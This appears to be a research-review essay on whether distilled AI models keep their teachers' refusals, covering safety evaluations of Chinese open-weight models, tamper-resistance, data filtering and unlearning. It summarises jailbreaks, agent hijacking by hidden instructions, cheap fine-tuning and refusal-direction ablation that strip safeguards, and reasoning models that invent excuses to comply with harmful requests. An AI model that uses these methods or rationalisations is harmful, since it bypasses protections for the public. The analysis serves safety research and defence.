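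The effect can be very large in reasoning models. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models before and after training on subjects such as math and code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests in the StrongReject benchmark before this training, and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. One of them, s1.1-7B, had trained on only 1,000 examples.

These models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the requests as safe or unsafe, they were right at least 95% of the time. But their reasoning traces often contained an excuse for answering. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses. Excuses like this appeared in the traces for 20% to 60% of the harmful requests that the models fulfilled, even though s1.1's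 training data contained none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user". Yong and Bach then had s1.1 rewrite the sentence containing the excuse. With the new sentence, the model's internal state no longer shifted toward compliance.

Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they made R1's students answer without reasoning first. The 7-billion-parameter student's share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. So it could refuse almost every request in the test, but its reasoning usually led it to answer.

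The same problem can occur without copying. Some of Yong and Bach's models learned by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's answers, and they also became less safe. A lab that had never copied Claude would still need to check whether reasoning training had damaged its model's refusals.

### Students of better-guarded teachers

A fairer test of Anthropic's claim would use a teacher that refuses reliably. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, came closer by using only teachers and students that had already had safety training. Each teacher had 7 to 9 billion weights, and its student was a smaller model from the same family. The students trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions, partly from the teacher's probabilities and partly from reference answers.

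They tried a chat format, which includes the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and a plain format, which leaves the markers out. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests on two tests.

| Student | HarmBench: before | After, plain | After, chat | SORRY-Bench: before | After, plain | After, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
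| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

All three students became less safe with the chat format, so the teacher's safeguards didn't protect them. The decline in safety ranged from about 4 to 35 points, and the plain format avoided much of it. The choice of format, which most developers would consider routine, mattered as much as anything about the teacher.

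Refusals can also survive distillation almost unchanged. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) had two safety-trained models answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned students on the answers. The students complied with 2% and 6% of harmful requests, compared with 1% and 4% for their teachers. But each student was the same model as its teacher, so fine-tuning on the answers could be expected to change it little.

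A rival lab would normally have only the teacher's text and would train a student built on a different model. Jahan and Sun (2025) tested this case in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. For about $12, they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model based on the older Llama 2. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful medical prompts, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for the Llama 3 model before fine-tuning.

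That is weak evidence about Claude, because the test used only 50 prompts and the teacher, Meditron, was poorly guarded, failing on two-thirds of them. The student also wasn't a good copy, since by one measure its answers to ordinary medical questions resembled Meditron's less than the untuned Llama's did. In a larger test with 5,000 machine-written prompts, the student was still the least safe, failing on 65%, compared with 49% for Meditron and 48% for the untuned Llama.

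### Teaching a student to refuse

Distillation can also transfer refusals if the developer collects them. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told R1 to refuse when it identified a serious risk, and kept 15,000 traces that ended in a clear refusal. Training on these traces raised the refusal rate of R1's 32-billion-parameter student from 26.5% to 81% on a set of unsafe prompts, and from 4.8% to 18.8% on safe prompts. The 7-billion-parameter student refused 88.8% of the safe prompts, which would make it useless for many purposes.

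Far fewer examples may be enough. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had R1 respond to about 41,000 harmful requests while reasoning about a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the team kept 1,000 of the best, covering a variety of dangers, and fine-tuned five of R1's students on them. The table gives average scores on four safety tests and five reasoning tests, and includes the ordinary chat models that Alibaba and Meta released at the same sizes.

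| Model size (billions of weights) | Safety: ordinary chat model | Safety: R1's student | Safety: student after STAR-1 | Reasoning: R1's student | Reasoning: student after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 | 81.6% | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen, 7 | 80.7% | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama, 8 | 85.0% | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen, 14 | 86.5% | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
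| Qwen, 32 | 88.0% | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

All the students ended up safer than the ordinary chat models and lost little reasoning ability. Training the 8-billion-weight student took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. Yong and Bach needed only 50 of STAR-1's safety examples, which they added to s1.1's 1,000 examples before training the model again from the start. It then refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before.

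However, the choice of examples strongly affects both how safe the student becomes and how much ability it loses. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned R1's 7-billion-weight student on 40,000 safe responses with reasoning, which raised its StrongReject score only from 36% to 53%. When GPT-3.5 wrote the responses instead, the score reached 95%, but the student's score on a programming test fell from 39% to 15%. *Safety Tax* (2025) similarly found that training a reasoning model on direct refusals reduced its reasoning accuracy by 31%, compared with 7% for Jiang and colleagues' examples.

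Training on copied refusals can even make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three models on safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, and they became easier to jailbreak. Using only simple refusals reversed the effect in two of them. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported a similar problem with R1's safe answers, because the reasoning behind them often contained risky patterns, such as a lack of awareness of the danger. Removing every reasoning trace with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data.

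Since small sets can work, even a few refusals among the answers collected from Claude might be useful. MiniMax allegedly collected 13 million exchanges. If one in 10,000 contained a refusal, MiniMax would have 1,300 refusals, more than the number of examples in STAR-1. Most would concern coding rather than, say, biological weapons, and they would probably have little effect if left scattered among millions of helpful answers. But MiniMax could pick them out and train on them separately.

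### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example from their work, in which they told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too.

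König and colleagues tested whether a student model can inherit weakened refusals from its teacher. They weakened refusals in two teacher models by altering the models' internal state while they answered harmless prompts. They did this at five strengths and trained a separate student on each set of answers. At the highest strength, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, although the student was trained only on harmless questions and answers.

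The transfer ratio is the student's increase in compliance divided by the teacher's. The unaltered Qwen teacher complied with 4% of requests and its student with 6%. The altered teacher complied with 92% and its student with 60%, so the ratio was (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. Compliance transferred less to the Llama students. When their teacher complied with 45% of requests, the student complied with 5%, though the student's rate reached 33% at the highest strength.

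A hidden trait probably passes from teacher to student because both start with the same weights. The teacher acquires the trait through a small shift in its weights, which slightly affects everything it writes. Training the student on that writing shifts its weights in a similar direction. In a student with different starting weights, training on the same text would change different connections, so there would be no reason for the trait to reappear. König and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues' results suggest the effect may fail between very different models.

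Rival labs' models rarely share starting weights. Each major developer normally begins pretraining from its own random weights, and often uses its own architecture. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's weights, so Moonshot or Alibaba couldn't start from them without stealing them. Models do share starting weights when a company distills its own model, or when two companies build on the same open-weight model. Even then, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small adapter instead of all the weights. König and colleagues used a version of LoRA.

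A model can still pass refusals to an unrelated model through text that contains them, or through a form of distillation that requires more access to the teacher. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a teacher that had learned safe behavior during pretraining guided students, including larger ones from another model family, as they wrote their own answers. During later fine-tuning, the students retained their refusals better than models with ordinary safety training, though not as well as the teacher. This method required the teacher's output probabilities and the prompts from its safety training, which an outsider using fraudulent accounts wouldn't have.

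### Why the student's developer matters most

Knowing that a model was distilled tells us little about its safety. *aiXamine* (2026) tested two distilled versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The one distilled from R1 was much easier to attack than the original, while Cogito's, made with a different distillation method, was harder to attack. Across many other models, *aiXamine* found that the developer's choices in later training affected safety more than the model's size did.

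Anthropic is therefore right that a student won't reliably inherit its teacher's safeguards. But whether the student refuses harmful requests depends mainly on what its own developer does next. The developer can add refusal training, test the model after every later round of training, and filter its inputs and outputs. A company that can afford to train a large model can easily afford a thousand good examples for refusal training.

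Making the refusals hold up against skilled attackers takes more work. After safety training, Zhang and colleagues' 32-billion-weight student gave no harmful help when they asked for it directly, but an automated jailbreaking method still got an average harm score of 0.27 out of 1, down from 0.73 before the training. A lab in a hurry to release its model might skip the extra work, whether or not it had trained on Claude's answers.

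## How do the accused labs' models respond to harmful requests?

A developer can cheaply teach a distilled model to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI publish their models' weights, so outsiders can test how well those models refuse. In tests from 2026, the labs' newest models refused almost every openly harmful request. But researchers easily got around those refusals, and the models rarely refused hacking tasks that looked like ordinary technical exercises.

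### The first official tests

Most of the official tests come from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 it published results for three DeepSeek models: the original R1, the May 2025 update (R1-0528) and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most resistant of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, clearly had a preferred result, since Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". But a gap this wide is hard to explain by bias in the choice of questions.

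CAISI didn't test the models under quite the same conditions, though. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of the weights. This can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the others. So CAISI tested R1 without the separate risk control system that DeepSeek runs around it, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 may have had their developers' filters switched on.

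Like DeepSeek's models, gpt-oss comes without filters, so it is the fairest comparison. TechRepublic reports that the American models complied with 5% to 12% of jailbroken requests. If that range includes gpt-oss, refusal training alone can usually resist jailbreaks that worked on DeepSeek's models almost every time.

CAISI also tested agents for a different weakness, hijacking, in which the user asks for nothing harmful but someone else hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details.

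Later official tests often left refusals out. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it measured hacking, programming, science, math and political censorship. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on the questions asked, compared with 7% in English. Those figures don't show whether the model would help someone make a weapon. An independent safety evaluation of a later Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, found that it refused far fewer weapons requests than comparable closed models.

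### Openly harmful requests and technical ones

DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in spring 2026, seems very well guarded in some tests and hardly guarded in others. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the AI safety research group FAR.AI, found that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but that its protection was easy to defeat. AISI, however, was "largely unimpeded by safeguards" when it tested the model's hacking ability. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but AISI got past these refusals by trying again a few times.

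Both findings can be true because the requests were different. FAR.AI's direct requests were plainly harmful, while AISI's tasks involved finding and exploiting security flaws, which people who defend computer systems also practice. A model trained to detect bad intentions may not detect any in such tasks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same split within one model, which refused most requests for help with cyberattacks but never refused to continue a task that involved developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). CAISI wrote 30 cyberattack requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. There were ten exploit tasks, each allowing up to 300 messages.

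GLM-5.2 was also more willing than the American models to answer sensitive biology questions, and its answers were more detailed. But it answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI graded how fully a model answered but not whether the answer was correct, so a detailed but useless answer would count against a model as much as a dangerous one.

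For these refusal tests, CAISI left the American models' system-level safeguards on, including any filters for particular subjects. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as someone who downloaded the model might. This is a sensible way to compare what a user can get from each model, but it doesn't show whether Z.AI's refusal training is worse than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because some of the American models' refusals may have come from the filters. CAISI also didn't test Z.AI's own service, which might refuse more than the model does without added filters.

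### What happened when Britain and America tested Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, shortly before the White House accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. A joint British and American evaluation published a week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

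The assessment shows that K3 will help with this kind of work and how well it does it. It can't show whether K3 refuses less than its rivals, because the institutes didn't publish a refusal rate for K3 and switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. They also didn't test how K3 handled requests about biological or chemical weapons.

One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can and earns credit for up to 16 milestones. The lowest involve reaching the faulty code and making it crash. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

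K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That is roughly five milestones per flaw for K3 and 12 for the American models. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models in that average are unnamed.

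The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to copying out data, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. The table shows how far each model got within a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
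| Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the two best in earlier tests |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

K3's average makes it look closer to finishing than it was, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed explains. The network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because it had a route deliberately built into it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

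Results for K3 can also depend on who is running it. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested it once through Moonshot's service, with the company's filter active, and once from the published weights on another company's machines, without the filter. A refusal in the first setup might have come from the filter. K3 also reasoned before answering in the first setup but not in the second, which could also explain any difference between the results.

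Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but that its safeguards were easy to bypass.

### Did K3 learn only what Claude was allowed to show?

K3's weak score on ExploitBench is surprising because the model is close to the frontier on general benchmarks. It was about 5 points behind Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and ahead of it at building web pages. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is weaker on ExploitBench than on general benchmarks.

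Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about offensive hacking. If Moonshot collected Claude's answers through ordinary accounts, it would have got plenty of programming and agent work but very few working exploits. A model trained on those answers would learn to program well without learning much about attacking software. The institutes compared K3 with American models whose filters were off, so they measured skills that a distiller would have seen little of in Claude's answers.

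If this is right, a teacher model's filters protect against copying in a way its refusals don't, because the student would lack some of the knowledge the filters kept back. A copy without safeguards would then be less dangerous than its general abilities suggest, at least until its developer taught it the missing skills some other way.

The results for the simulated network partly fit this idea. K3 got about 60% as far as the leading American models there, but earned only 42% of their score on ExploitBench. Attacking a network relies more on general agent skills, such as planning and using tools over many steps, and Anthropic says those were among the skills Moonshot wanted from Claude. However, the two scores measure such different things that the fit may be a coincidence.

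There are several other explanations that don't involve distillation. One is that general benchmarks have become too easy to separate the best models. GLM-5.2 has a similar profile to K3, and CAISI tested it on a wider range of subjects. The table gives percentage scores, again with the American models' system-level safeguards off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
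|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (high school competition math) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

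All four models score close to 100% on the math test, so it can't show which one is better. They differ more on harder tests, including PortBench, which involves translating programs from one language to another and has nothing to do with hacking. GLM-5.2 got 53% of GPT-5.5's score on both PortBench and ExploitBench. Anthropic and OpenAI have no reason to block translation requests like these, so filters can't explain the gap on PortBench. The comparison with the two Claude models gives more support to selective copying, because GLM-5.2 falls further behind them on exploits than on PortBench.

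Chinese developers may also prepare their models for well-known tests, as Clark suspected Moonshot of doing with K3. PortBench isn't public, so nobody outside CAISI can train a model for it. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. On CAISI's own set of tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4-Pro fell behind on hacking puzzles, but it also scored 46% on a mostly private set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

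Timing probably matters too. The best American models improved at hacking very quickly in 2026, so a model only a few months behind could score far lower on ExploitBench. K3's 32.2% is much closer to the scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were both publicly available before K3 came out, than to the 76.2% average. These scores come from two evaluations and aren't exactly comparable. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4% in one and 24.4% in the other.

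Moonshot may have had other priorities. A lab can use reinforcement learning, with no teacher model, to train a model to write exploits, because a program can check whether an exploit works. This training takes computing power and specially built practice tasks, and a company that sells coding and office tools might prefer to put those resources toward what its customers need.

K3.1 Pro provides a partial test of whether Claude's filters set a lasting limit on what Moonshot's models could do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. Moonshot said it had reduced the new model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed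 about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. So Moonshot needed only about three months to make up much of whatever K3 lacked, at least for attacks on networks. Claude's filters may have delayed Moonshot, but they evidently didn't set a lasting limit.

Selective copying is plausible and may explain part of K3's weakness, but there is little evidence for it. K3's ExploitBench score is based on 41 flaws in a single piece of software, and because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only a few of their usual tests on it. We don't know how it would have done on PortBench. Researchers could test the idea better by training two copies of the same open-weight model on a frontier model's answers about programming and security, one on answers collected with the filters on and the other on answers collected with them off. If selective copying is real, the copy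 trained on filtered answers should do clearly worse at exploits and about as well at everything else. Anthropic or OpenAI could run this test privately on their own models.

### Are weak safeguards a sign of distillation?

None of the official evaluations compares a model trained on Claude's answers with an otherwise identical one that wasn't. When a Chinese model answers a harmful question, we can't tell from the answer whether distillation weakened its refusals or its developer never put much work into them.

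Some evidence suggests that a model's safeguards depend mostly on its developer, not on whether it was distilled. CAISI found R1-0528 harder to jailbreak than the original R1. If the American agencies are right that DeepSeek kept collecting answers, its safeguards improved even though the newer model had more American models to learn from. The improvement could have been larger without distillation.

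Safeguards also vary widely among American companies, including those that accuse others of distilling their models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's estimates of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading American models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI tried, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. Google has itself complained about distillation of Gemini and is not a typical suspect, so a weak safeguard alone is poor evidence that a model is a copy.

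The variation among Chinese models supports the same conclusion. The American agencies accuse Z.AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distillation, but CAISI found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 more reluctant to answer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models it tested, and possibly harder to jailbreak. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, the model at the center of the dispute over Fable, and K3.1 Pro refuses nearly every direct request for help with an attack. Even if K3 did learn from Claude, Moonshot was still able to train its successor to refuse such requests.

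## Can safeguards survive in a model whose weights anyone can change?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model refuses nearly every openly harmful request, but anyone who downloads it can train it further, which would probably remove those refusals. Researchers have been trying to build safeguards that withstand such training. The best results so far come from never teaching a model the dangerous material, though this works much better for some subjects than for others.

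### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training is very short compared with pretraining and leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Someone who wants an answer the model was trained to refuse therefore only has to change how it responds, without teaching it the subject.

A little more fine-tuning is usually enough to remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight chat version of Meta's Llama 2. Afterwards it refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests, and its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Meta had used about 1.7 million hours of chip time to pretrain the model, which at $2 an hour would cost about $3.4 million, more than 10,000 times as much as the fine-tuning.

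Anyone who has a model's weights can also interfere with its internal signals. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models in 2024 and found that harmful requests shifted these numbers in a consistent direction in each model. When they blocked the shift, the models mostly stopped refusing. When they added the shift to harmless requests, the models refused those too. Blocking it had little effect on scores in tests of knowledge and math, though the models did worse on a test of whether they repeat popular misconceptions.

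AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" by someone with the weights. Altering a model as large as K3.1 Pro would cost more than altering Llama 2, because it takes far more hardware. But only one person has to do it, since the altered weights are as easy to share as the originals.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues made the best-known early attempt at a lasting safeguard in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Their method, TAR, rehearses the attack during training. It starts with a model that has already had its dangerous knowledge suppressed, then repeats these steps many times:

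1. Make a temporary copy of the model and fine-tune it to bring the dangerous knowledge back.
2. Measure how well that worked.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would work less well.
4. Check that the model still handles ordinary text as before, and correct it if it doesn't.

In simplified form, the training minimizes this sum:

Loss = a × (dangerous ability after the simulated attack) + b × (damage to ordinary ability)

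The developer chooses a and b. A larger a makes the model harder to tamper with, and a larger b preserves more of its usefulness.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They tested it with multiple-choice questions, a proxy for knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. After a range of fine-tuning attacks, the protected model averaged about 31% on the biology questions, while models protected by earlier methods mostly recovered to around 60%. But the protection also lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge from about 67% to 55%, a loss few developers would accept in a product.

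Later in 2024, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues tested TAR and another defense and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. Sometimes reshuffling the attacker's training examples was enough. A defense trained against certain attacks may work mainly against those, and an attacker can keep trying others.

Newer defenses don't seem to have solved this problem. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) is pessimistic about them, as its title suggests. Defenses are also hard to compare, because researchers choose different attacks and measure success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". It offers a common set of nine tampering attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models, some with special defenses.

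### Leaving the dangerous material out

If a model never learned something, fine-tuning can't recover it, so an attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harder this makes an attack.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. Before training, they searched the data for terms associated with biological threats. Removing every document with these terms would have removed a lot of harmless biology, so in one version of the filter, another model read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. Filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

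They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this attack, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Unlike TAR, the filtering caused no measurable loss of other abilities.

Three hundred million tokens is about as much text as 2,500 books. An amateur would have trouble collecting that much specialized material, though a government wouldn't. Training on it would take little compute, since it is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. Filtering can therefore make the knowledge much slower and harder to restore, but not impossible.

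Filtering may also be harder for frontier models. DeepSeek's V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If a filter had let through dangerous text amounting to one token in 100,000, the model would have trained on 148 million tokens of it, about half as many as the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used. A larger model may also be better at working out the filtered material from the ordinary science it has learned.

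A model that lacks some information can still use it if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put relevant text in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. An agent with a search tool could look for such text itself. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for answers in their field better than novices do, so a model that lacks knowledge of biology might also search badly. Filtering would then still have some value for a model connected to the internet, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

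O'Brien and colleagues also tried a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal signals when the model deals with a dangerous subject. It made models less able to use dangerous text in a prompt, but fine-tuning could remove the safeguard. Casper and colleagues say nobody has yet found a safeguard that both stops a model from using dangerous information it is given and resists tampering.

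### Can a finished model forget?

Developers have to filter data before training, whereas unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. A typical method trains the model to do badly on the dangerous subject while keeping its performance on everything else.

A model can stop showing knowledge without losing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that researchers have defeated leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

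In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues studied why this happens, using small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In one experiment the model had to forget Korean but keep English, and in another it had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Researchers first tested unlearning under the best possible conditions. They trained one model on everything and another on everything except the unwanted subject, then trained the first to imitate the second. The first model then answered as if it had never learned the subject. But it relearned the subject much faster than the second model learned it, because its weights still contained most of what it needed.

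They then trained a new model to imitate the same answers, starting from random weights. The new model relearned the subject about as slowly as a model that had never seen it. Training on the teacher's answers had passed on only the abilities those answers displayed. Kimi K3 might have learned few hacking skills from Claude for the same reason, if Claude's filters blocked answers that showed those skills. Here, though, the developer deliberately keeps the ability out of the new model.

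Distilling a whole model from scratch costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise called UNDO. The developer unlearns the subject, makes a copy of the resulting model, partly scrambles the copy's weights, and trains the copy to imitate the unscrambled model. Each scrambled weight is calculated like this:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × random number

The setting α controls how much of each weight in the copy comes from a random number instead of the old weight. At 0, the copy is identical to the unlearned model and keeps its hidden knowledge, while at 1 nothing of the old weights remains and the copy has to learn everything again. If a weight is 0.50 and the random number is −0.10, an α of 0.6 gives a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × (−0.10), or 0.14. A higher α removes more of the hidden knowledge, but the copy then needs more training to recover its useful abilities.

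At its strongest, UNDO made models as hard to retrain as models trained on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60% to 80% of the computing power of training from scratch, and someone had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted. It would still be expensive for a frontier model. If the original training run cost $300 million, UNDO would add $180 million to $240 million. Using less noise would lower the cost but weaken the protection.

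UNDO's strongest results come from tests with languages and arithmetic, where it is easy to specify what the model should forget. Lee and colleagues also found that UNDO made unlearning more robust on questions related to weapons, but they didn't test it on anything close to a frontier model. Like filtering, UNDO doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt.

### How much hacking ability did Moonshot remove?

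When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had reduced the model's hacking ability. This reduction is an unusual test of data removal at close to frontier scale. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the most detailed account of that part of the announcement.

Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final rounds of training, and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the public version and kept the general programming tasks.

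Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including Linux and Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses, with the software's usual protections switched on.

A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the data removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model. Moonshot hasn't published the test, but all four scores are exactly what a test with 21 tasks would produce:

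| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |

A test with 42 or 63 tasks would fit too. But if there were only 21, removing the data changed the score by only two tasks, which could easily be luck. Two equally good models, each with an 86% chance of solving any given task, would differ by two or more tasks about half the time. This estimate probably overstates the role of luck, since both versions would tend to fail the same hard tasks. Even so, the true effect could be much larger than 9.5 points, or close to zero.

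Taken at face value, the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The unfiltered version scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the released version scored 47.7 points higher. It is more likely that most of the improvement came from general programming and agent training than that Moonshot's filter missed a lot of security material. A model that can read unfamiliar code, work out why it fails and keep trying different fixes has most of the skills it needs to write an exploit. Knowledge of biological weapons depends more on particular facts, so it is easier to separate from the rest of biology.

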